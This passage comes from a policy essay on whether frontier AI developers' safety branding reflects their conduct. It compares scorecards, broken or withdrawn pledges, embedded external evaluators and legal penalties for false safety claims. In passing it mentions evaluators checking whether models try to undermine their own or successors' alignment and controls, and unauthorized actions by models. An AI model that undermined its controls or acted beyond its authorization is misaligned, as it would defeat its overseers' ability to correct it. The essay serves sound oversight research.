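It is also unclear how much investors rewarded the signatories. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no unusual movement in the signatories' share prices in the days after the announcement. Dammann and Lawrence found a gain but warned that it may be a statistical artifact. Any reward may have come from officials and the public instead.

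### Why would a harmful firm do more visible good?

Kotchen and Moon (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, followed nearly 3,000 listed companies over 15 years and found that companies that did more harm also did more good. They explain the good deeds as attempts to offset earlier harm.

Kotchen and Moon found that companies usually made amends in the area where they had done the damage. A company with a poor environmental record did more for the environment, and the same was true of human rights and community relations. But companies with governance problems tended to do good in other areas instead of fixing how they were run. By analogy, an AI developer criticized over who controls it could respond by publishing more safety research, which would not answer the criticism even if the research were excellent.

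This evidence shows that an outsider can't assume that a company with many good deeds has done little harm. It doesn't establish that companies with more visible good deeds are less sincere. A company that sincerely regrets an oil spill would also spend more on the environment afterward, and a company under heavy public scrutiny might have more of both its good and bad conduct recorded.

### Where members behaved better

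ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effect on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it requires companies to have certain procedures and doesn't set limits on pollution. But a facility must pass an outside audit to be certified.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash analyzed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that members also pollute less on average. Joining improved these facilities' reputations, as it did for members of TRUSTe and Responsible Care, so a reward for membership doesn't have to attract worse firms or make them careless.

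Potoski and Prakash credit the standard itself more than the audits. The standard is open to many kinds of facility and requires them to set up systems that find the causes of violations. Such a system can also save the facility money, so a careless manager who joined for the certificate would have a tool for preventing violations and some reason to use it. If that is right, the best programs both identify good firms and make it easier for ordinary firms to behave well.

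### When the threat of exposure makes firms say less

Better checking for misleading claims can make companies disclose less. In 2011 the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell showed this effect in a model where companies choose which environmental results to disclose and face the threat of being exposed.

In an example with invented numbers, a company has one good result and one bad one. Publishing only the good one is worth 4 to it, publishing nothing is worth 2, and publishing both is worth 1. Silence is worth more than full disclosure because outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never measured anything. If nobody checks, the company publishes only the good result.

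Now suppose activists investigate half of all companies that publish results, and any company caught hiding a bad result loses 6. Publishing only the good result is then worth 4 − 3 = 1 on average, so the company publishes nothing, and the public no longer learns even the good result. If publishing both results had been worth 3, the same threat would have led the company to disclose everything. The threat of exposure therefore leads to full disclosure only when the audience thinks better of a company with a mixed record than of one that publishes nothing.

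Lenox also points out that activists may target the firms that release detailed information, because those are the firms they can examine. An AI developer that publishes most of its test results and gets attacked for leaving out a few may publish fewer next time. Even if the attack was fair, outsiders would then have less evidence for judging the developer's other claims. Critics can reduce this risk by criticizing silent developers at least as harshly.

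### What the failed programs had in common

| Program | What joining required | Outside check | Members compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | A fee and mostly self-assessment | Weak | Less trustworthy |
| BBBOnLine seal | A fee and a detailed review | Yes | Slightly better, not statistically significant |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Adopting the codes | None | Dirtier |
| Roundtable statement | A signature | None | More violations but higher ratings |
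| ISO 14001 | A management system that passes an audit | Yes | Better compliance |

Five programs are a small sample, and researchers may prefer to study programs that already look suspicious. Still, four conditions recur in the programs where worse firms made the claim. The claim was easy to make, checking was weak, members rarely or never lost their status for bad conduct, and much of the reward came from the status itself. The worked example of a reversed signal has similar features.

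Checking applicants seems to matter most. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold similar seals at similar prices in the same market, and the one that examined its applicants did better. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programs share clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and pressure from outside the industry, such as the threat of regulation.

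The low cost of making a claim is a less decisive condition, since TRUSTe's fee didn't keep untrustworthy sites out. Publishing a safety framework costs a frontier developer very little compared with its revenue, so most AI safety claims meet this condition. Commitments that delay a release meet it less well.

Weak checking is a more serious problem in AI than it was in any of these industries, because pollution, spills and labor violations leave official records and skipped safety tests don't. Outside evaluators at some companies and California's law against certain false statements begin to address this problem.

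Each AI developer writes its own safety policy, decides whether it has complied and can change the text, so nobody can expel it from the policy. If developers formed a club that could expel members, the club would face the limits Lenox describes.

The last condition, that firms are rewarded for the status itself, is met when buyers only want a policy on file, but not when researchers leave after losing faith in their employer.

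### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

King and Lenox could find a difference between members and non-members because they had data on about 1,500 firms. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so one company's bad year could reverse the result of a similar comparison. But with so few companies, outsiders can watch each one individually. In the 1980s, the public mostly couldn't tell one chemical company from another, so the companies shared a reputation. AI developers have separate reputations, so each has more reason to protect its own and to make itself look good.

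The nuclear power industry is a closer match in this respect. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's finding that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and the United States has no AI regulator with powers like the commission's.

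AI also changes faster than the industries in these studies. The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members took eight years to rise from zero to 3.4%, and King and Lenox needed several years of data to compare rates of improvement. A frontier developer may release several models in that time and rewrite its safety policy more than once. By the time researchers could show that a particular commitment attracted careless developers, the commitment might no longer exist. A long record of safe releases would also be less reassuring than a long record of clean factories, because the next model may be able to do things that no earlier one could.

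The biggest difference between these industries and AI is the kind of harm involved. Every study here counted frequent, fairly small harms, such as junk email, routine pollution or fines of a few thousand dollars. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because they happen too rarely to reveal much about a firm. Their data therefore couldn't address disasters like Bhopal, which did the most to bring about Responsible Care. The AI harm that matters most may happen once or never, so nobody can judge developers by waiting to see which of them cause it.

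Researchers could instead count smaller failures, such as promised tests that a developer didn't run or unauthorized actions by its models. Nobody knows how well those failures would predict a catastrophe. A factory that leaks a little every week may be no more likely to explode than a cleaner one. A developer could also fix its minor failures because outsiders count them, while neglecting dangers that outsiders can't see.

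## Do the developers with the strongest safety reputations keep their promises?

If safety branding is informative, the AI developers that talk most about safety should also behave most carefully. If it is uninformative, they should behave no more or less carefully than others, and if it is a reverse signal, they should behave less carefully. To tell which is true, outsiders need measures of conduct that don't come from the branding itself, and few exist.

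Comparing developers' records requires counting the promises each has made as well as those it has broken. A developer that breaks four of its 20 promises has broken more than one that breaks two of four, but it has kept 80% of them instead of half. A developer that makes no promises can't break any. Even a perfect record doesn't prove sincerity, since an insincere developer can keep its promises just to protect a valuable reputation.

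### Three scorecards

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed over the following year. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to guard the weights (the files that contain a trained model). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%.

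A company got a point only if it had itself published evidence that it kept its promise. Wang and colleagues left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that every company could control its own score. That is fair to the companies, but it means the scores measure how well they document their conduct. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, though some may protect them well and have good reason not to describe how. The method can also overstate a company's record. OpenAI's score, for example, covers 2024, when the head of one of its main safety teams resigned and complained about a lack of computing power.

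In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. Companies lost points for vague wording such as "may consider", but the researchers took each policy at face value and did not check whether the company followed it. They warn that assessments like theirs might encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputations.

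These grades therefore measure safety branding more than conduct, and even on branding, Anthropic scores barely higher than OpenAI. The researchers scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before a major change in February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader in scope. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked seven outside experts to grade nine developers in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic came first overall with a C+.

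Part of the index directly rewards branding. The grade for information sharing, one of the six areas, depends partly on whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. Anthropic got its best grade, a B+, in this area and its worst, a D+, in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

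The current harms area comes closest to measuring conduct. It covers models' performance on safety tests, the robustness of their safeguards, companies' responses to serious incidents, and military use. The table compares the grades in this area with those for published safety frameworks, and adds the scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Developer | Score for written policy | Index grade overall | Index grade for frameworks | Index grade for current harms |
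|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | No policy | D− | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No policy | D− | D− | C− |
| xAI | 16% | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No policy | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | No policy | F | F | F |

We can treat the framework grade as a measure of what developers say about safety and the current-harms grade as a measure of what they do, then compare the two rankings using a rank correlation. This is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For the nine developers it is about 0.74, which favors the view that safety branding is informative.

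But this result depends on the top three developers. Among the other six, the correlation is only 0.06. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which publish no framework, got better grades for current harms than Meta, which publishes a detailed one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may do well on both lists because they have the money and staff to write long policies and build good safeguards. The experts also knew which developer they were grading, so its reputation could have influenced its grades.

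Tests of models' behavior avoid some of these problems. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that leading models differ greatly in how they behave when they act on their own, and that open-weight models (those that anyone can download) do worst. Developers of open-weight models also tend to do less safety branding, so this result too is consistent with safety branding being an informative signal. But a developer that cared only about sales would still want its models to behave well, because their behavior is part of the product.

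A company can also have a good policy and act in ways that undermine it. The index's reviewers gave Meta reasonable marks for its written whistleblowing policy but criticized the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Developers are usually short of computing power, so this looked like a significant sacrifice.

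In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike had already resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it.

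OpenAI had never said how much of the computing power the team would get each year, so it could have argued that it had until 2027 to deliver the rest. That argument became hard to make once OpenAI disbanded the team. Although the promise contained an exact figure, outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping it, and they learned of the shortfall only because people who knew about it talked to a journalist.

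Several safety researchers reacted by leaving OpenAI around that time. Investors did not seem to mind, and in October 2024 they put another $6.6 billion into the company at a valuation of $157 billion.

### Google's late safety report

Google had promised the White House that it would publish safety information about significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it also promised to be open about how it managed severe risks. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card.

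Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks later and then added more detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

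A delay of a few weeks is at most a small breach. But by calling a model experimental, a company can release it to the public while postponing the disclosure it promised. Google's staff, customers and investors did not visibly react.

Developers with weaker safety reputations have done worse. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no model card, though its policy committed it to sharing test results. A draft of that policy required extra precautions for models whose cyberattack capabilities exceeded certain limits. Grok 4 exceeded those limits, and the final policy, which xAI published in August, left them out. Six other companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, promised at Seoul to publish a safety policy but had not done so when the researchers made their assessment.

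### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time (original wording, quoted by PC Gamer).

Anthropic's pause commitment had an exception. At first, it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research center GovAI, that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the commitment was binding, and didn't correct people who believed it.

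On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment. It kept its existing safeguards but moved many of the stricter future ones, including protecting model weights from theft by governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises a delay in two situations. If the company has a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a developer would be most tempted to cut corners.

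Anthropic mainly argues that pausing while other developers continue could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the planned safeguards.

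Anthropic replaced the old promise with more disclosure. It will publish a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They think it is better for a company to admit what it won't do than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because the consequences would be so expensive. Their main reservation about the new policy is that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review of the reports required only in narrow circumstances.

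Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything.

Anthropic had kept an earlier and cheaper commitment in the policy. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, before it was certain that its models required them. The safeguards were mainly meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic later described their cost as reasonable. But in the same month it narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that such insiders added little to the risks in question.

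The pause commitment improved Anthropic's reputation for more than two years, and Anthropic withdrew it before having to stop training a model. This would have suited an insincere developer, but a sincere developer that came to believe pausing alone was dangerous would also have withdrawn the commitment. The open announcement is slightly better evidence of sincerity than silence would have been, because Anthropic could have relied on the exception instead.

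Anthropic suffered no obvious penalty, and its revenue kept growing quickly. Jacob Coxon joined because of its safety reputation about two months after the change. He publicly criticized the company when he resigned in September, and Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had largely avoided such rebukes from departing researchers until then.

The reaction is hard to interpret because the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum on the day the new policy came out, and Anthropic rejected the ultimatum two days later. Many people who might have heard about the dropped safety promise heard instead that the company had stood by its principles.

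The policy also remained useful to Anthropic's image. The company cited its Responsible Scaling Policy when it defended its record after Coxon's resignation. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out when to slow development. The policy still does this, but for far fewer situations than before.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four cited their competitors as a reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Since the developers with the highest overall grades all retreated, this is little evidence of which is the most sincere.

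### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and that it uses safety branding "to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

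More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who heads an institute that has warned about superintelligence for decades. Guillaume Verdon also signed, though he founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Some signatories have commercial interests, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another company, River AI. But the signatories' interests differ so much that no single ulterior motive could explain all their signatures.

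*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's three charges. The first is that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic has openly done both, arguing that less careful companies would otherwise build it first. An insincere developer could make the same argument. Anthropic has also delayed its next training run, although it no longer has a general promise to pause.

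The second charge is that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges in its February policy change. The center is right about what Anthropic dropped, but "quietly" is hard to defend, because Anthropic announced the new policy on its website and explained why it had changed. The word better fits Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard in May 2025, just as the standard was about to apply.

The third charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The draft bill that leaked in October supports this, while the company's endorsement of California's SB 53 counts against it. The statement refers only to "self-serving regulation", which could mean rules that are too weak or strict rules meant to crush smaller competitors. People who think Anthropic wants either kind can agree with that phrase, so the breadth of the coalition is weaker evidence for this charge than it seems.

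The chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute signed the statement, as did David Krueger, one of the seven experts who graded companies for the institute's index, which had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. The two positions are compatible, because a company can be more careful than all its rivals without being as careful as its image suggests.

If every charge in the statement were true, Anthropic's reputation would be better than its conduct, and people who trusted it completely would be mistaken. But its safety branding would be a reversed signal only if it behaved worse than developers that say less about safety. The statement doesn't claim that it does, and it accuses Anthropic's rivals of joining the same race.

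Anthropic had answered much of this in September, before the statement appeared, when a spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The claim about safeguards is also a comparison with rivals, so it could be true even if the signatories are right that the company isn't safe. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic employees who backed Coxon, considered today's models low risk but conceded that the company, though trying its best, was not clearly on track to solve alignment.

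Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that Anthropic's policy has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm that AI is already doing. People have used Claude to commit fraud, to try to write malicious software and to steal data from the Mexican government. By her standard, Anthropic could keep every promise in its policy and still not deserve its reputation for safety.

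Anthropic's shares rose on November 19, their first day of trading, but that doesn't show that investors rejected the charges. The rise was measured from a price that the company and its banks had set the day before, and companies often set that price below what investors are willing to pay. The main facts behind the statement had also been public for months, so investors could already have taken them into account. Some may have believed every charge and bought anyway, because a developer that won't pause on its own can expect to sell more. Any harm from the statement may appear later, if researchers turn down Anthropic's job offers or lawmakers stop listening to it.

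### What can about ten companies show?

A comparison of nine or ten developers can reliably detect only a very strong relationship between what developers say about safety and what they do. If the true correlation were 0.5, which most social scientists would consider substantial, researchers would need about 29 developers for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual significance level. If it were 0.3, they would need about 85.

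The scores make it unlikely that the developers that talk most about safety are the most careless. If they were, Anthropic should be near the bottom for current harms, and it is at the top. All three developers with failing overall grades have weak safety reputations. But there are too few companies to detect a milder tendency in that direction, like the one Edelman found among websites with privacy seals.

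Following each developer over time partly avoids this problem, because outsiders can see what happens to a promise as it becomes harder to keep. Anthropic introduced safeguards that it could manage, but withdrew its promise to pause without ever having had to act on it. OpenAI announced that it would give a fifth of its computing power to safety, but didn't deliver it when its teams were competing for chips. We would expect this from insincere developers, but also from sincere ones that thought falling behind would be worse for safety than breaking a promise.

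A better test would be for two rival developers to have to keep or break the same expensive commitment at the same time. The Pentagon dispute came closest, since Anthropic refused the department's terms and OpenAI reached an agreement. But that dispute concerned military use and drew intense public attention. No two developers have yet had to decide, at the same time and under the same pressure, whether to hold back a dangerous model.

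## What would make safety claims costly for insincere developers again?

An insincere developer risks little by copying a safety promise if it expects to break the promise unseen. In the reversed example, buyers pay 8 for the promise and researchers' full confidence is worth another 6. The developer therefore gains 14, while a 5% chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of only 1. Outsiders can try to change four quantities: the chance of exposure, the loss that exposure brings, the cost of making the claim, and the reward for a claim that nobody has checked.

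A higher chance of exposure or a bigger loss hurts only developers that break their promises. If the loss is 20, copying a promise that everyone believes stops being profitable when the chance of exposure reaches 70%, because the expected loss then equals the 14 gained from being believed. But a fee for making the claim hurts both kinds of developer. A sincere developer spends 9 on keeping its promise, so it gains 5 if everyone believes it, while an insincere one gains 13. A fee of 6 would therefore stop the sincere developer from making the claim, but not the insincere one. Removing the 8 that comes from buyers ends the reversal, but it also leaves the sincere developer with no reason to promise anything, since it would spend 9 to gain 6.

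### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Georgetown University policy research center CSET, describes four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the sender bears the cost.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | A large testing facility |
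| Installment costs | In the future, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing verification of AI systems, or tools that account for how data centers use their chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Tying hands means making a commitment that brings a penalty if broken. It comes closest to what the reversed example needs, because a developer that keeps its word is not penalized. It fails if nobody notices or minds the breach, and Anthropic suffered no obvious penalty when it dropped its promise to pause. A testing facility costs the same whoever builds it, so building one distinguishes sincere developers from insincere ones only if the sincere ones get more use out of it. Ongoing verification is harder to fake, because the developer has to behave well for as long as the inspections last.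 Interpretability research is weaker evidence of sincerity, because it can also improve the product.

### Anthropic's delay in hindsight

*Decoding Intentions* contrasts how OpenAI and Anthropic behaved around the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023 OpenAI published a long document on the risks of GPT-4 and its efforts to reduce them. The document made less of an impression than it might have because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a rush among its competitors. Anthropic held back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similar product. Giving up early revenue made its commitment to safety more credible. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious reason to flatter its rival.

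The delay looks less expensive now that Anthropic has become one of the world's most valuable companies. Suppose waiting cost it 5 in early sales. An insincere company in its place would have released the chatbot if it expected a reputation for restraint to bring back only 1, but would have waited if it expected 8. Anthropic's success doesn't prove that the delay was a calculated investment, because nobody could have foreseen a listing at $1.5 trillion and the delay may have contributed little to it. But a young company competing with OpenAI for staff and capital could reasonably have expected some benefit from looking different.

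Anthropic's success weakens delaying a model as a signal more for other developers than for Anthropic. A company that delays a model in 2026 has seen how well a reputation for restraint can go with commercial success, so outsiders can infer less from its delay than they could from Anthropic's. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may think about the costs of a signal differently from governments. An official might see a delay as a sacrifice when the company sees it as marketing.

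A signal can also go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could reassure rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. It identifies two problems that also apply to companies. Stakes can grow until a penalty that once looked large no longer deters anyone, and the sender's motives can change as its people change or gain power. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence about the small company that made the decision than about a company with far more staff, shareholders and money at stake.

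### Letting evaluators inside

Outsiders who test only a finished model can miss most of the ways a developer might break its promises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, therefore argues that evaluators need the same access as employees. It wants to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

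In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators such access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions.

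On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to find out whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

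| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff, under a pledge of ongoing access | Apollo Research: six staff for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Scope | Employee-like access | Topics agreed in advance |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November report | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | No veto. METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depend on them | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay. Apollo Research can explain the limits of its work |
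| Withdrawal | Anthropic can end the arrangement | OpenAI can decline to renew the pilots |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI can plausibly say it kept this general pledge, even though it fell short of Altman's specific promise.

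METR's first months at Anthropic show what an evaluator can reveal by reading private reports. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR read the private version of the report, which was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but outsiders learned how selective it was only because an evaluator had seen both versions.

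The same assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can still withhold. The evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A sincere developer would want to protect such information, but an insincere one could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. This problem is smaller because METR has the right to disclose when its conclusions depend on redacted evidence, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

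Even a modest chance of detection can make a difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that employees reveal a skipped test, and an independent 20% chance that an evaluator finds and reports it. The combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, which is above the 25% at which the reversed example no longer holds. But the evaluator adds to the risk only for tests within its scope. If a developer knows its evaluators will look only at alignment tests, it can skip a cybersecurity test and face only the 10% risk from employees, so broad access matters more than the number of evaluators.

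In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), Gyges argued that METR couldn't do this job because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR is therefore more independent of Anthropic than TRUSTe was of the websites it certified, but its staff may still hesitate to criticize friends or risk losing access they value.

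Anthropic's power to end the arrangement matters less if everyone would notice Anthropic using it. Expelling METR soon after a critical report would look like an admission, so a developer with a valuable reputation has reason to put up with criticism. Letting a six-week pilot expire attracts much less attention. A developer would make a firmer commitment by agreeing to a long fixed term and letting the evaluators publish a statement if the developer ended it early.

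### What can a false safety claim cost?

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its framework. Anthropic brought in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace, so the fine itself is a weak deterrent unless there are many violations. An official finding that a developer had lied about safety could harm it much more, because recruits and customers would hear about it.

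False statements in a prospectus can be far more expensive. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's shares fell 10% below their offering price of $83 because a safety claim turned out to be false, the losses on the 980 million shares in the main offering would be about $8 billion.

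The law on opinions comes close to testing sincerity directly. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can count as false if the company doesn't hold it. A developer that wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" without believing it would be at greater legal risk than one that was honestly mistaken. Investors would still need evidence of what managers believed, but a lawsuit that survives its early stages can force a company to hand over internal messages, so lawsuits can increase the chance that insincerity is exposed as well as the loss if it is.

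However, securities law protects investors, who may not lose anything when a developer is careless. State consumer-protection laws cover statements made to ordinary users. Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on policies for the industry.

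These laws often set a penalty for each violation, such as up to $2,500 under California's unfair competition law. If a court counted a million users as a million violations, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, though courts have discretion over both the count and the amount. The suits concern harm to ChatGPT's users, whom lawyers can identify. A false claim about catastrophic risk would be harder to sue over, because the catastrophe may not have happened and the customers who heard the claim may have received the product they wanted.

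### Why vague claims are safer

US courts distinguish statements of fact from puffery, which is praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. Evidence can contradict a company's promise to test every model for 30 days before release, but it is unclear exactly what would disprove "we take safety seriously". In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in the health insurer Cigna because the company's statements about integrity and compliance were too generic to mislead them.

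Context can make a general safety claim grounds for a lawsuit. After an explosion at a Massey Energy mine killed 29 people in 2010, investors sued the company over its statements about safety. Massey had promoted its safety record and published accident rates to support it. The court let the case proceed, and Massey's new owner later settled for $265 million. An AI developer that makes safety central to its image might likewise find it hard to argue that nobody relied on its safety claims.

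Anthropic tells investors that its Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to help ensure that the company is managed in a way that "responsibly balances its goals". A court would struggle to judge whether a balance is responsible. Anthropic's statement that the trust can generally elect most of the board is much easier to check, and therefore more informative.

Heavier penalties for false statements may lead developers to make fewer checkable statements. Suppose a specific promise is worth 6 to a developer, a vague one is worth 3, and the penalty for breaking the specific one is 40. A sincere developer with a 10% chance of breaking the specific promise by accident would expect to lose 4 and keep only 2, so it would do better to be vague. An insincere developer would also be vague, and the audience could not tell the two apart by their promises.

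SB 53 partly avoids this by exempting good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. If the exemption halved the sincere developer's chance of a penalty, the specific promise would earn it 6 − 2 = 4, more than the vague one. But the exemption doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework itself, so developers have a reason to put fewer firm commitments in their frameworks. Anthropic loosened its framework less than two months after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law played a part.

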